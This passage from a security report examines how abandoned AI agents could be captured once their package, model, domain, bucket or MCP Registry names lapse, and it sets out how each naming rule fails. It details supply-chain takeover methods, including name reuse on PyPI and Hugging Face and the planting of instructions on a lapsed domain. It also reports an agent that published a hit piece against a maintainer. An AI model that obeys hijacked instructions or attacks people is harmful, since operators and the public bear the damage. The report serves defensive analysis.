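In *RFC 2*, a message in the debate over the policy, Rose (2017) warned that installers could suddenly pick up a different project with different dependencies. Rose also expected version numbers to collide, especially if both projects numbered their releases in the same way. Even a reference to an exact version might then lead to the wrong software.

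PyPI prevents some collisions by never accepting the same filename twice. A filename combines the project's name, version and file type. But one version can have several files, such as source code and ready-built packages called wheels. If the former owner uploaded only source code for version 1.0, a new owner could add a wheel to that version.

PyPI has since narrowed this gap. In July 2026 it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The restriction was meant to stop attackers with stolen publishing credentials from adding malware to old, trusted releases, but it should also apply to a new owner. It disrupts little legitimate work, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a wheel for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. PyPI warns users not to rely on the restriction yet, because no standard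 defines when a release is closed.

Rose also wanted to prohibit reusing names that people were still downloading steadily. Langa (2017), in *RFC 2*, replied that the draft already required download statistics to indicate that nobody was using the package. But the policy does not define "used". Stufft (2017), in *Outstanding questions for PEP 541*, considered a month without use a reasonable guideline and preferred to leave the interpretation to the administrators. He argued that a simple download count would not work because mirrors, which keep copies of the whole index, download every package. Some mirrors use the same installer as ordinary users.

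An agent that installs a package once a day accounts for about 30 downloads a month, which an administrator could easily mistake for mirror traffic. An agent that checks for updates once a quarter may not appear in a given month's figures. Rose had a similar worry because his company kept its own copies of everything it used and rarely downloaded from PyPI. Furman (2017), in *RFC 2*, answered that the company could use those copies or run its own package server. That advice is reasonable for a company with staff, but an abandoned agent would have nobody to follow it.

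### When the owner deletes the project

Before an owner deletes a project, PyPI warns that the name will become available to any other user, in a message reproduced in the forum thread *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*. PyPI has no cooling-off period and does not apply the download test to deleted projects, so another user can claim a deleted package's name while thousands of machines still request it.

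PyPI routinely blocks reuse of a name after its administrators remove a malicious package, and it rejects names that look too much like an existing one. *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?* describes an owner who deleted a project called `depl` so that another developer could have the name. PyPI then refused to give the new developer the name because it was too similar to `depi`. An administrator released the name on request and pointed out that the owner could have avoided the problem by adding the developer as a second owner before leaving.

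The next table compares the firm's choices, again assuming that somebody switches the agent off on day 200.

| What happens on day 0 | Earliest date a stranger could get the name | Capture window |
|---|---|---|
| The firm deletes the project | Day 0 | 200 days |
| The firm disappears, having published a release that day | Day 407, if PyPI approves | None |
| The firm disappears, a year after its last release | Day 42, if PyPI approves | Up to 158 days |
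| The firm keeps the project and still answers email | Never, unless it agrees | None |

Attackers were using deleted names by March 2023, when the security company ReversingLabs found malware in `termcolour`, a package whose original version had disappeared from PyPI four months earlier. Its researchers then tried to claim the names of 111 projects removed over three days in April and obtained 19 (17%). This is a poor estimate of how often a stranger could claim the name of a legitimate deleted package, because some of the other projects had contained malware or had names resembling existing ones, and PyPI eventually stopped the test account for creating too many projects.

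The security company JFrog studied the problem on a larger scale in its 2024 *Revival Hijack* research. Its researchers published a harmless package as version 1.0.0, deleted it, and then published different code as version 4.0.0 under the same name from another account. The standard installer, pip, listed the second package as an ordinary update and installed it without a warning.

JFrog counted about 120,000 removed packages. It excluded malware and spam, then kept only those with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity. This left over 22,000 packages that it considered open to capture. An average of 309 more packages leave PyPI each month. The count includes some obscure packages, because six months of activity was enough to qualify. JFrog did not try to register all 22,000 names, so PyPI's similarity rule might have blocked some.

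In May 2024 the researchers registered dozens of the most downloaded names and filled them with empty packages. Three months later, the packages had been downloaded almost 200,000 times. Nearly 90% of the downloads were for `jaydebeapi3`, which its owner had deleted in April 2019. IntelliJ IDEA, a popular programming tool, was still recommending it five years later. Two of the other packages were dependencies of 80 popular GitHub repositories.

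JFrog calls the download figures conservative. It gave its packages the version number 0.0.0.1 so that machines with an old copy would not treat them as updates, whereas an attacker would choose a very high number. But JFrog overlooked the mirrors Stufft described when it assumed that nearly every download would have run an attacker's code. For packages with only a few hundred downloads in three months, mirrors could account for much of the total.

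A later repeat gives better evidence that people were installing such packages. In *Revival Hijacking*, Protsenko registered 168 deleted names and recorded 32,036 downloads in about a week. Each package stopped the installation with an error message that linked to an explanation on his website, and that page received eight times as many views as before. PyPI, which does not allow this kind of security research on its platform, disabled his accounts.

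AI models can also suggest removed packages to programmers. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) identified at least 23 names that models still suggested after PyPI or npm, the JavaScript registry, had removed malware published under them. The study describes such names as natural targets for attackers, although npm had already put its own placeholders under 13 of them and PyPI normally blocks the names of malicious packages it removes. Another 15 names belonged to packages no longer published on npm and may be easier to claim.

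### Captures after deletion

On 27 March 2024, after almost four years without an update, the owner of `pingdomv3`, a package for working with a website monitoring service, published a version that told users to stop using it. He deleted the project three days later. Almost immediately, a stranger registered the name and uploaded the same code with a higher version number. On 12 April the stranger added a program that was meant to download and run more code, but only on Jenkins, a system that automatically builds and tests software. JFrog found the program that day, and PyPI removed the package and blocked the name. When JFrog requested the additional code, the server returned nothing, so the attacker's aim is unknown.

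The owner had warned users before leaving, which many owners do not do. However, a warning does not stop automated builds from installing a package, and deleting the project allowed a stranger to claim its name.

In late 2025 somebody took over `umap` after its author had deleted it. The author had published version 0.1.1 only as source code, and the new owner uploaded a wheel with the same version number. An agent that asked for version 0.1.1 without checking a hash could have received the new owner's wheel. That wheel was empty, but the next version sent basic information about the user's computer to its publisher. OSV's *MAL-2025-192992* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, classes the package as a probable security test with little potential for harm. The 14-day limit on old releases may not prevent this, because a release in a newly registered project could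 count as new.

Some users of `umap` never received the stranger's files, because PyPI keeps a deleted project's files on its servers and anyone with the exact address can still download them. The tool uv records these addresses in a lock file, which lists the exact packages a program uses. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), by Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at, found that people had downloaded the last legitimate version of `umap` more than 1,000 times since 1 January 2026, mostly through such lock files. An abandoned agent with a lock file like this would keep installing the original package as long as nobody regenerated the file. If the file listed a malicious package, the agent would keep installing that too, even after PyPI had removed it.

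### Attempts to limit deletion

JFrog reported its findings to PyPI in June 2024 and asked it to prohibit the reuse of names. PyPI replied that it already warned owners before deletion and prevented anyone from replacing specific versions, in line with principles from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It added that discussions about changing the deletion policy had begun in July 2022 but were unresolved. The principles are a weak defence of allowing name reuse, because separate OpenSSF guidance says that never reusing a name is a security best practice.

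*PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed letting owners delete a project only within 72 hours of uploading its files, with an exception for test versions. Owners could still have marked an older release as one to avoid, which keeps it available to programs that ask for that exact version. Nine of the 13 package registries compared in the proposal restricted deletion. The proposal would have protected most established names, because an owner who can't delete a project can't release its name.

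Woodruff and Challande decided against exempting packages with few downloads, an exemption that an earlier proposal, *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?*, had included. They argued that specialised packages can be essential to a small number of users, and that a package with few recent downloads may still keep older systems running. Both points apply to software that an abandoned agent uses.

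They withdrew the proposal in September 2025 after discussion led to the conclusion that a PEP was not necessarily the right way to change PyPI's deletion policy. This left open whether PyPI should limit deletion. In March 2026 CERT.at reported that strangers could still claim the names of deleted projects. It recommends archiving a project instead, which marks it as no longer maintained but keeps its name and files in place. The firm could archive `firm-tools` as easily as delete it, and archiving would be much safer for the agent.

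On npm, owners can unpublish a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, according to npm. Nobody can reuse a version number that the package has already had. If an owner unpublishes every version, npm blocks new versions under that name for only 24 hours. The limits on unpublishing mainly protect packages with many users. If 42 agents each install a package once a day and nobody else uses it, it gets 294 downloads a week, and the owner can still unpublish it. The check for dependent packages would not count the agents unless they were themselves packages on npm.

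### Expired email domains

A stranger can avoid all of these rules by taking over the owner's account, as happened to `ctx`. The package's last release was in December 2014, and its owner's email domain had expired in December 2016, according to CrowdStrike's *Detecting Poisoned Python Packages*. On 14 May 2022 the attacker registered the domain and reset the account's password. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2022) puts the reset just over 12 minutes after the registration.

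The attacker then deleted the original releases and uploaded malicious ones that collected the computer's environment variables, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2022-199* (2022). These variables often contain passwords and access keys. The package had been downloaded more than 27,000 times by the time PyPI stopped the attack on 24 May, according to Risky Biz News, which cited the full incident report. Under PEP 541, a stranger who wanted the name for a different project would have had to show that nobody was using it.

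PyPI uses a service called Domainr to check whether the domains in its users' email addresses are expiring. It began with a bulk check in April 2025. If a domain has entered redemption, the 30-day stage after a registrar deletes it, PyPI stops treating addresses at that domain as verified and no longer sends password resets to them.

The redemption period is a useful time to act because the former holder has failed to renew the domain but no one else can register it yet. The expiry date is less reliable because the public record may already show an automatic renewal. PyPI describes the checks as daily but also gives an interval of 30 days, so it probably checks some domains each day and each one about once a month. A monthly check should fall within the 30-day redemption period, and the five days of pending deletion leave a small margin before the domain is released.

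The first batch accounted for about 1,500 of the more than 1,800 addresses that lost their verified status between June and August 2025. This total is a count of addresses at risk, not of prevented attacks. PyPI's review of 2025 lists the check among the year's security measures but gives no newer total. PyPI could have missed a domain that a stranger had registered before the first check, because it would have looked like any other active domain.

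Maven Central, by contrast, never repeats its check of a publisher's domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues could determine when publishers lost the domain for 4,053 of its namespaces. Of these, 547 (13.5%) had new versions after the loss, though the original publishers may have released many of those versions.

PyPI's check matters most for accounts last used before 2024, because any account active since then must have a second login factor, and controlling its email address is no longer enough to take it over. An attacker could still ask PyPI's staff to recover the account. The staff may request proof from the owner's accounts on other services, but the attacker may be able to provide it if those accounts use the same expired domain. PyPI therefore advises owners to add a second email address at another domain and to protect their other accounts with a second factor, both of which must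 be done before the owner disappears.

PyPI's check probably misses a domain that a registrar auctions before deletion, because the domain never enters redemption. PyPI acknowledges that it will not detect the transfer of a domain that does not expire, since it assumes that both parties have agreed. But the former holder of an auctioned domain may be dead or may never have noticed the contract clause that permits the sale. The buyer could then receive a password reset for an old account with no second factor, as the attacker did with `ctx`.

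PyPI could reduce this risk by also watching for changes to a domain's nameservers or mail servers, which may occur when a registrar parks an expired domain. This would cause false alarms when honest owners change email providers, but most of them could verify their address again. An owner who had also forgotten the password would need help from PyPI's support staff, who already handled 2,221 account recoveries in 2025.

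## AI model names on Hugging Face and tool names in the MCP Registry

When security researchers tested Hugging Face in 2025, anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The company does not appear to have announced a rule against this since. The MCP Registry, the official registry of tools for AI agents, grants each name to whoever controls a matching domain or GitHub account, so a stranger who obtains either one can publish under the old name.

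A model's name on Hugging Face consists of its author's name and the model's own name, like a repository's address on GitHub. The author can be a person or an organisation, and no two authors can have the same name. The firm in the earlier example might have published a model as `firm/agent-model`, which its agent downloads whenever it starts. Programs often request a model by name alone, which gets them the latest version.

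Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository that can hold code as well as weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who takes over a model's name may therefore be able to run code on the agent's machine. The replacement model could also do harm without extra code, because the agent relies on the model to decide what to do.

### Deleted authors and transferred models

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways a stranger can take over a model's name. Both researchers work for Unit 42, which later studied redirected cloud data.

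In one case, the author deletes its account, which also deletes its models. Requests for those models return a "not found" error until somebody registers the author's name again and creates a model with the old name. During the outage, users can notice the problem and choose another model, but an abandoned agent may keep requesting the old one.

In the other case, the author first transfers the model to a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano illustrate this with a fictional organisation, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old organisation. Hugging Face redirects requests for `DentalAI/toothfAIry` to `Dentalligence/toothfAIry`, so dental software that uses the old name continues to work. If a stranger then registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, the stranger's model overrides the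 redirect without causing an outage for users.

A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, also indicates that a new repository should take precedence over a redirect. A user had renamed a repository, deleted it and created another under the original name, but links still led to the deleted one. A reply attributed the problem to the browser's cache and mentioned a change that should fix it permanently. Giving the new repository precedence makes sense when the same owner reuses a name, but it also lets a stranger replace a model that has moved.

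Dentalligence could have prevented the takeover by keeping the empty DentalAI organisation, since nobody can register a name that is in use. Transferring a repository doesn't require closing the old account. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, an administrator of one organisation can move a repository to another if they have at least write access there. Moving a repository directly between users requires help from Hugging Face.

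### Tests on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Many people use Hugging Face models without visiting the site, because cloud platforms offer the same models in their own catalogues. Saraf and Balassiano searched these catalogues for models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They found several in Google's Vertex AI, including some marked as verified for deployment, and several in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

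For each platform, the researchers registered the name of one of the missing authors, uploaded their own model under the old name and deployed it from the catalogue. Both deployments gave them remote access to the environment that ran the model. At Google, that environment was a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. At Microsoft, they gained the deployed service's permissions, which they considered a starting point for entering a customer's wider Azure environment. They removed the harmful code after each test.

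Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub for projects that load Hugging Face models by name and checked whether each model author's account still existed. They report thousands of projects, some of them popular, that used names a stranger could claim. Some of these names were in default settings, so a user could download such a model without choosing it. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, also listed several models with the same weakness.

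Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells security assessments for AI systems and advertises one in the article, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. The two deployments are still good evidence because they worked on the platforms' own catalogues. The GitHub search is harder to assess because the researchers give no exact count and do not name the projects, and some of the code may no longer be in use.

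The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose author no longer exists and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents anyone from deploying them on Vertex AI. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but report no specific change by either. In September 2025 they considered the risk unresolved.

Google's scan removes a deleted author's entries from Google's catalogue, usually within a day of the deletion, but it does not affect when the name becomes available on Hugging Face. If a stranger registers the name before the next check, the scan could miss the change because an author with that name would exist again. Google could prevent this by recording which account originally held the name, but Saraf and Balassiano do not describe how the scan works. The scan does not protect agents that download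 directly from Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face's current rule

Hugging Face does not appear to have published a rule that holds or retires the names of deleted accounts. The best evidence is still the 2025 tests, in which researchers registered such names. The researchers do not report how long the names had been free, so there may have been a short cooling-off period. If there was none, and the firm deleted its account on day 0, a stranger would have the full 200 days to claim the name before somebody switched the agent off.

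The rules for renaming an account are also unclear. In *How to change your username*, a forum thread from mid-2026, a user without inside knowledge collected public evidence for someone who wanted to rename an organisation. In its documentation, Hugging Face promises a redirect when an owner renames or transfers a single repository. The user found no such promise for renaming a whole organisation, and no statement on whether the old name stays reserved. Another user had asked about those redirects in June 2026 but got no official answer.

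The same thread describes a problem from 2022, when the redirect from an old model name worked in a browser and in Git but failed in Transformers, a widely used library for loading models. Developers merged a fix that August. A redirect that works in a browser may therefore still fail for an agent.

A firm that disappears without deleting its account is in a better position. In another forum thread, *Claiming inactive username*, a user asked for a name whose holder had published no models or datasets and seemed to have been inactive for a long time. Someone who was apparently a staff member replied that Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. The reply has no visible date and describes only the practice at the time, but Hugging Face does not appear to have withdrawn it.

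Hugging Face staff can still intervene in a name dispute. According to the mid-2026 thread, in December 2024 they changed a personal account that was using a name an organisation wanted, though the account may have belonged to the person asking. An inactive author probably keeps its name, but Hugging Face does not formally promise this.

### Pinning a model to a revision

Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request an exact commit instead of just a model's name. In the Transformers library, developers do this by setting `revision` to a commit ID. The setting also accepts labels such as branch names, but as on GitHub, only a commit ID protects against substitution.

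| Who holds the name | Request by name alone | Request by name and commit ID |
|---|---|---|
| The original author | The latest version | The chosen version |
| Nobody, after a deletion | An error | An error |
| Nobody, after a transfer and deletion | The latest version, through a redirect | The chosen version, through a redirect |
| A stranger who has re-created the model | The stranger's model | An error, unless the stranger has uploaded the original commit |

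Pinning a model to a specific commit makes a program reject a stranger's version under the same name, but it can't bring back the original if the author has deleted it. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports that pinning ensures a program will fetch the trusted version even if the name changes hands, which is too optimistic for deleted models. If somebody with a complete copy uploaded the same commit under the old name, the pinned program would receive the original content again.

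An agent that must keep running after its author leaves needs its own copy of the model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend storing a copy in a trusted place, such as a local disk, an internal registry or cloud storage. The local disk is the safest of these for an abandoned agent. A copy in a cloud bucket depends on the bucket's name, which strangers may be able to claim when the operator's account closes.

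An agent that downloads a pinned model each time it starts could keep running normally after the model is deleted, then stop working at its next restart. An operator who still maintains the agent can fix this by choosing another model.

### How the MCP Registry grants names

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server, the program that provides the tools, can run on the agent's own machine or on someone else's.

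The MCP Registry is the official central directory of public MCP servers. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP. Each entry gives the server's name and version, and the package to install or the web address to connect to. The registry is still in preview, and its operators warn that its rules may change and its data may be reset.

A publisher cannot choose the first part of a server's name freely. The MCP Registry's authentication guide ties it to something the publisher already controls:

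| What the publisher controls | Example of a permitted name |
|---|---|
| The GitHub account `firm` | `io.github.firm/agent-tools` |
| The domain example.com | `com.example/agent-tools` |

For a name based on GitHub, the publisher logs in to the account or publishes through GitHub Actions. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its name. Previously, any member could do so, and could therefore overwrite the organisation's servers.

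For a name based on a domain, the publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public key in a DNS record or in a file on the domain's website. The registry then checks that the person logging in has the matching private key, which shows only that they control the domain now. Someone who registers the domain after it lapses can therefore pass the check by creating a new key pair and putting their own public key on the domain, without the original publisher's private key.

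Unlike a publisher on Maven Central, a firm that loses control of its domain's DNS record and website can no longer use the domain to log in to the MCP Registry. Its existing entries remain, and the next holder of the domain can add to them.

GitHub usernames pose a similar problem because they become available 90 days after an account is deleted, or immediately after it is renamed. GitHub's *Deleting an organization account* advises anyone who wants an organisation's name available sooner to rename the organisation. A stranger who then registers `firm` can presumably log in to the registry and publish under `io.github.firm`. GitHub accounts have permanent ID numbers that would distinguish the stranger from the firm, but the registry's guide describes permissions only in terms of account names.

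GitHub's retirement of heavily used repository names doesn't prevent this, because the username remains available and the registry doesn't require a repository called `agent-tools`. Someone can therefore reuse a server's name in the registry even when GitHub blocks reuse of its repository address.

A stranger might also gain a smaller set of names by taking over only a subdomain. If tools.example.com still points to a deleted cloud resource, whoever claims that resource can put a file on the subdomain's website. That should be enough to publish under `com.example.tools`, even though the firm still holds example.com. The holder of the whole domain can use a DNS record to prove control of its subdomains too, according to the MCP Registry's developer guide.

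### What a new holder could publish

A new holder could not rewrite a server's published versions but could add another, which many clients would treat as an update. The registry's rules on versions and status changes allow the following:

| Action under the old name | Open to a new holder? |
|---|---|
| Publish a new version and make it the latest | Yes |
| Change the metadata of an existing version | No |
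| Reuse the number of an existing version | No |
| Mark old versions as deprecated or deleted | Yes |
| Make a deleted version active again | Yes |
| Replace a deleted version | Probably not |

According to the MCP Registry's versioning guide, each publication must have a unique version number, and nobody can change its metadata afterwards. If the firm's last version was 2.3.0, a stranger could publish 2.3.1 and the registry would mark it as the latest. A very high last version number would not prevent this, because the registry always treats a version as the latest if its name doesn't follow the usual format. A stranger could call a release "final" and it would outrank version 99.0.0. The registry advises other directories that copy its data to follow its choice of latest version.

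Anyone with permission to publish under a name in the MCP Registry can also mark one or all of the versions already published under it as active, deprecated or deleted, and can reverse the decision later. The registry's developers added this option in February 2026 so that publishers could withdraw insecure servers or direct users to a replacement. The MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that publishers cannot delete a server at all, but that answer appears to predate the change.

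Deleting a server from the MCP Registry hides it from ordinary listings but does not erase its record. Moderators use the same "deleted" status when they remove a server, and under the registry's moderation policy, the metadata stays available except in extreme cases. Because the record survives, a stranger probably can't reuse a deleted version's number. But the stranger could reactivate a version that the firm had withdrawn because of a security flaw.

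The status change can include a message of up to 500 characters, which the registry returns whenever a client looks up that version. The developers decided against a separate field for a server's successor, partly because trust is hard to transfer from one server to another. A stranger could still mark the firm's last version as deprecated and write a message recommending a different server. An agent that requests exactly version 2.3.0 would get the firm's original metadata with the stranger's message. The message can influence the agent only if the agent's software passes the text to the AI model.

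Fixed metadata also doesn't guarantee that an old entry will lead to the same tool. If version 2.3.0 gives a web address at example.com, whoever obtains that domain can answer requests without publishing anything in the registry. If the entry names a package instead, the risk depends on the package host's rules. On PyPI, for example, a stranger might obtain the package's name after its owner deletes the project.

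The registry checks whether a package belongs to the server that lists it. For example, MCP Registry's *Package types* requires the publisher of a Rust package to include the server's name in the package's description. This stops a publisher from claiming somebody else's package, but a new holder of the server's name can pass the check by creating another package that includes the same name.

These changes affect only agents or directories that check the registry again. An agent that already has the server's web address or package in its own configuration may never do so. For an agent that does check for new versions, the capture window is the same as for the domain or account behind the server's name: 146 days for the firm's domain, 110 days for a deleted GitHub account and 200 days for a renamed one.

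### Agent descriptions in the A2A protocol

Agents can also look for other agents. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, an agent card describes what an agent can do and where to send requests. A client can get the card from a standard path on the agent's domain, a directory or its own configuration.

A client that fetches a card from the standard path depends on the domain much as the registry does. A stranger who registers the lapsed domain can publish a new card there and direct requests to another machine. A client that has saved the old card will not load the new one, but the address in the saved card may be on the same domain, which the stranger now controls.

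A2A also lets publishers sign their cards. A signature protects the client only if the client already knows the original publisher's key and rejects cards without a valid signature. If the client instead gets the key from the same domain as the card, a stranger who takes over the domain can replace both.

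## Which rules protect an agent whose operator is gone

The naming systems covered so far differ in what releases a name, how long that takes and whether the former holder can get it back:

| Name | What triggers release | Wait before a stranger can claim it | Who can recover it first | What strangers can never claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain under ICANN's rules | A missed renewal | 35 to 80 days after expiry, or less through an auction | The former holder, until an auction sale or the last five days | Nothing |
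| Amazon S3 bucket | Deletion, or probably permanent closure of the account | Usually hours after deletion; 90 or 120 days after suspension for non-payment | Nobody after deletion; the customer, by paying in time, after suspension | Account regional names |
| Azure storage account | Deletion | 7 to 180 days, in conflicting answers from staff | The former tenant | No storage names |
| Google Cloud bucket | Deletion of the bucket or its project | Seconds for a bucket; possibly weeks for a project | The former holder, unless a stranger takes the name first | Nothing |
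| GitHub repository | The owner renames or deletes the account | None after a rename; 90 days after deletion | After a rename, the owner, by registering the old username again | Heavily used repositories |
| PyPI package | The owner deletes the project, or PyPI transfers it | None after deletion; about six weeks or more for a transfer | Nobody has priority after deletion; an owner who answers can refuse a transfer | Names that PyPI has blocked, such as those of malicious packages |
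| Hugging Face model | The author deletes the account | No published waiting period | No published right of recovery | No published category |
| MCP Registry server | A stranger obtains the domain or GitHub username behind it | As for that domain or username | As for that domain or username | The numbers of published versions |

An operator who goes silent normally keeps the names on their free GitHub, PyPI and Hugging Face accounts, but their domains and cloud storage lapse. Whether a stranger can capture an abandoned agent depends largely on whether the agent is still running when the first of its names becomes available.

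### A fictional agent and its names

Suppose a consultant runs an agent that answers routine customer questions for a few small shops. The agent runs on a server the consultant rented and paid for in advance. Each morning it reads its instructions from a page on the consultant's domain, clones a repository of tools from GitHub, installs the latest version of a Python package and loads a model from Hugging Face by name. The consultant publishes the tools, package and model from free accounts.

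The agent keeps its memory, a file of notes on earlier conversations, in an Amazon S3 bucket with an ordinary global name. The bucket accepts requests from the server's network address without a login.

The consultant vanishes on day 0, when the server has 300 days of paid time left and the latest release of the Python package is 30 days old. Nobody pays the AWS bill, so AWS suspends the account on day 45. The domain expires on day 60, so a stranger can normally register it between day 95 and day 140.

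| Day | What happens | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The consultant vanishes | Works as usual |
| 45 | AWS suspends the account | Loses access to its memory and continues without it |
| 60 | The domain expires | Reads its instructions until the registrar interrupts the DNS |
| 60 to 105 | The registrar deletes the domain | Gets errors and continues with its last instructions |
| 75 | AWS closes the account | Continues without its memory |
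| 95 to 140 | The domain becomes available | Reads a stranger's instructions if somebody registers the domain and re-creates the page |
| 135 or 165 | AWS closes the account permanently and probably releases the bucket's name | Uses a stranger's bucket for its memory if somebody claims the name |
| 300 | The server's paid time ends | Stops |
| 377 | PyPI could first transfer the package | Has already stopped |

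AWS could permanently close the account on either of two dates, because its guides are inconsistent about the last waiting period. The domain could also get a new owner earlier than the table shows, since bidding would open on day 86 under GoDaddy's timetable.

The GitHub and Hugging Face names have no release date, because the accounts still exist. If the consultant had deleted the accounts on day 0, a stranger might have been able to claim the model's name at once and the repository's address on day 90.

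Whoever registers the consultant's domain could still take over the free accounts if those accounts send password resets to an address at that domain and have no second login factor.

The bucket is dangerous in this example because the agent uses it without a login. If the agent had signed its requests with keys from the consultant's AWS account, AWS should have rejected those requests once the account closed, even after a stranger had claimed the bucket. The agent would still be exposed if it used a public web address or keys from another account that was still being paid for.

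### The order of lapses

The agent is exposed from the day the first of its names becomes available until the day it stops for good. If the names become available on days r₁, r₂ and so on, and the agent stops on day h, then

exposure = max(0, h − min(r₁, r₂, …))

where the list includes only names that the agent trusts without further checks. For the consultant's agent, exposure could last up to 300 − 95 = 205 days.

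Now suppose the agent runs on a server in the same AWS account as the bucket. When AWS closes an account, it withdraws access to its services, which can take several hours. The agent should therefore stop by about day 75, which is 20 days before a stranger could register the domain and at least 60 days before the bucket's name becomes available.

| How the consultant pays for the agent | When it stops | Window for the domain | Window for the bucket |
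|---|---|---|---|
| Through the same AWS account as the bucket | About day 75 | None | None |
| In advance, to a separate hosting company | Day 300 | 160 to 205 days | 135 or 165 days |
| From the agent's own income | When the money runs out | No fixed end | No fixed end |

The shared bill always protects the bucket, but it protects the domain only because of the dates in this example. If the domain had been due to expire on day 10, it could have become available on day 45, and the agent would have been exposed for up to 30 days, until AWS closed the account.

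Paying for the server in advance made the agent more reliable while the consultant was around but more dangerous afterwards. The consultant could have avoided the danger by paying for the domain further ahead than the server. One more year of registration would have moved the domain's expiry to day 425 and its earliest release to day 460, long after the server stopped. The extra year costs little and needs no change to the agent.

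An agent that earns money may never reach day h. Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. If such an agent depended on a domain its creator had registered by card, the domain would lapse while the agent kept running. Its successors might use the same domain.

An agent can also remain exposed after it runs out of money. Hu and Fangting point out that a blockchain agent with an empty wallet is only frozen, and anyone can revive it by adding funds, even decades later. A stranger could wait for the agent's domain to lapse, register it and then pay for the agent to run again.

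### Evidence that agents outlive their supervision

Outsiders often can't tell whether an agent has an operator. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent called MJ Rathbun, which publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent looked abandoned, and nobody knew who owned it until its operator came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. It is hard to know how closely the operator was watching it.

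Better figures exist for agents that a company has forgotten. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a study by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but they still had credentials and connections to company systems. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them.

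The 180-day figure is more useful, since some agents run only once a quarter and would look inactive after 60 days. Neither figure strictly measures abandonment, because the companies responsible for these idle agents still existed. Arrakis also studied only its own customers, who may not be typical.

However, idle agents can start again. According to Pogorelec, about a quarter of the dormant agents would run in response to an unsigned request from outside the organisation. In some cases, anyone who knew the right web address could start an agent. An attacker could therefore claim a lapsed name and then start an agent that depends on it. The agent would still have its old access, and 19% of the agents in the study had keys in their configuration that never expired. For agents like these, h is the day somebody removes the agent or its credentials, however long ago it last ran.

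No one appears to have published a case of a stranger capturing an AI agent through a lapsed name. The nearest case involves a package name that nobody had ever registered. Eriksen describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* how an AI model invented the name `react-codeshift` and people copied it into instructions for other agents. By the time Eriksen claimed the name on npm in January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories mentioned it. The empty package soon received downloads, some apparently from agents following those instructions.

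*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* identified agent tools that a stranger could take over through abandoned GitHub usernames, but it reported no attacks that had used this method.

The argument about agents therefore relies on cases from ordinary software. Attackers have captured the package `ctx` through an expired email domain, `pingdomv3` through a deleted project and `bignum` through an abandoned bucket. These cases are good evidence about an agent's code because an agent downloads packages the same way any other program does.

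They are weaker evidence about an agent's instructions. An AI model might refuse a strange order, but an attacker could write one that looked like routine work, such as sending a copy of every customer enquiry to another address. The agent also has no operator to notice or report a capture, so the lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

### Grace periods and cooling-off periods

A grace period helps only if somebody notices that the name has lapsed. ICANN describes interrupting a domain's service as a last way to inform the holder. The consultant can no longer notice the interruption, but the agent could respond to it.

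*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, advises operators to make agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a human reviewer. An abandoned agent has no reviewer, but it can still stop. Suppose the consultant had programmed the agent to shut down permanently after 14 days without valid instructions. A deleted domain stops working on the day of deletion at the latest, and nobody can register it for another 35 days. The agent in the example would therefore shut down by day 119, at least 21 days before a stranger could register the domain.

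This rule takes little effort to apply and tolerates a short fault on the website. It fails if the name passes to a new owner without an outage, as a domain can in an auction or a GitHub address can after a rename. The agent must also treat a registrar's "this domain has expired" page as a failure, not as new instructions.

A cooling-off period fully protects an agent only if the agent stops before the period ends. If ICANN held expired domains for another 90 days, the consultant's domain would first become available to strangers sometime between day 185 and day 230, and the window would shrink to between 70 and 115 days. If the agent's memory had been in an Azure storage account that the consultant deleted on day 0, even the longest reported hold, 180 days, would have left a window of 120 days.

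A long hold would still help agents with less server time left, but an agent that pays for its own servers could outlast any fixed hold.

### Permanent retirement and account-scoped names

These rules leave no period in which someone else can claim an abandoned name, but they cover few names. The consultant's repository is safe only because the account still exists. GitHub would not retire the repository's name if this agent were its only user, because one clone a day is far below the threshold.

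An account regional name, which AWS's *General purpose bucket naming rules* recommends for new buckets, would have protected the agent's memory. But the consultant would have had to choose one when creating the bucket.

Neither rule protects the page of instructions, because ICANN does not permanently retire domains and a domain name contains no account number. The consultant could protect the page by keeping it in an account regional bucket, where no stranger could replace it.

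### Pinning and signed instructions

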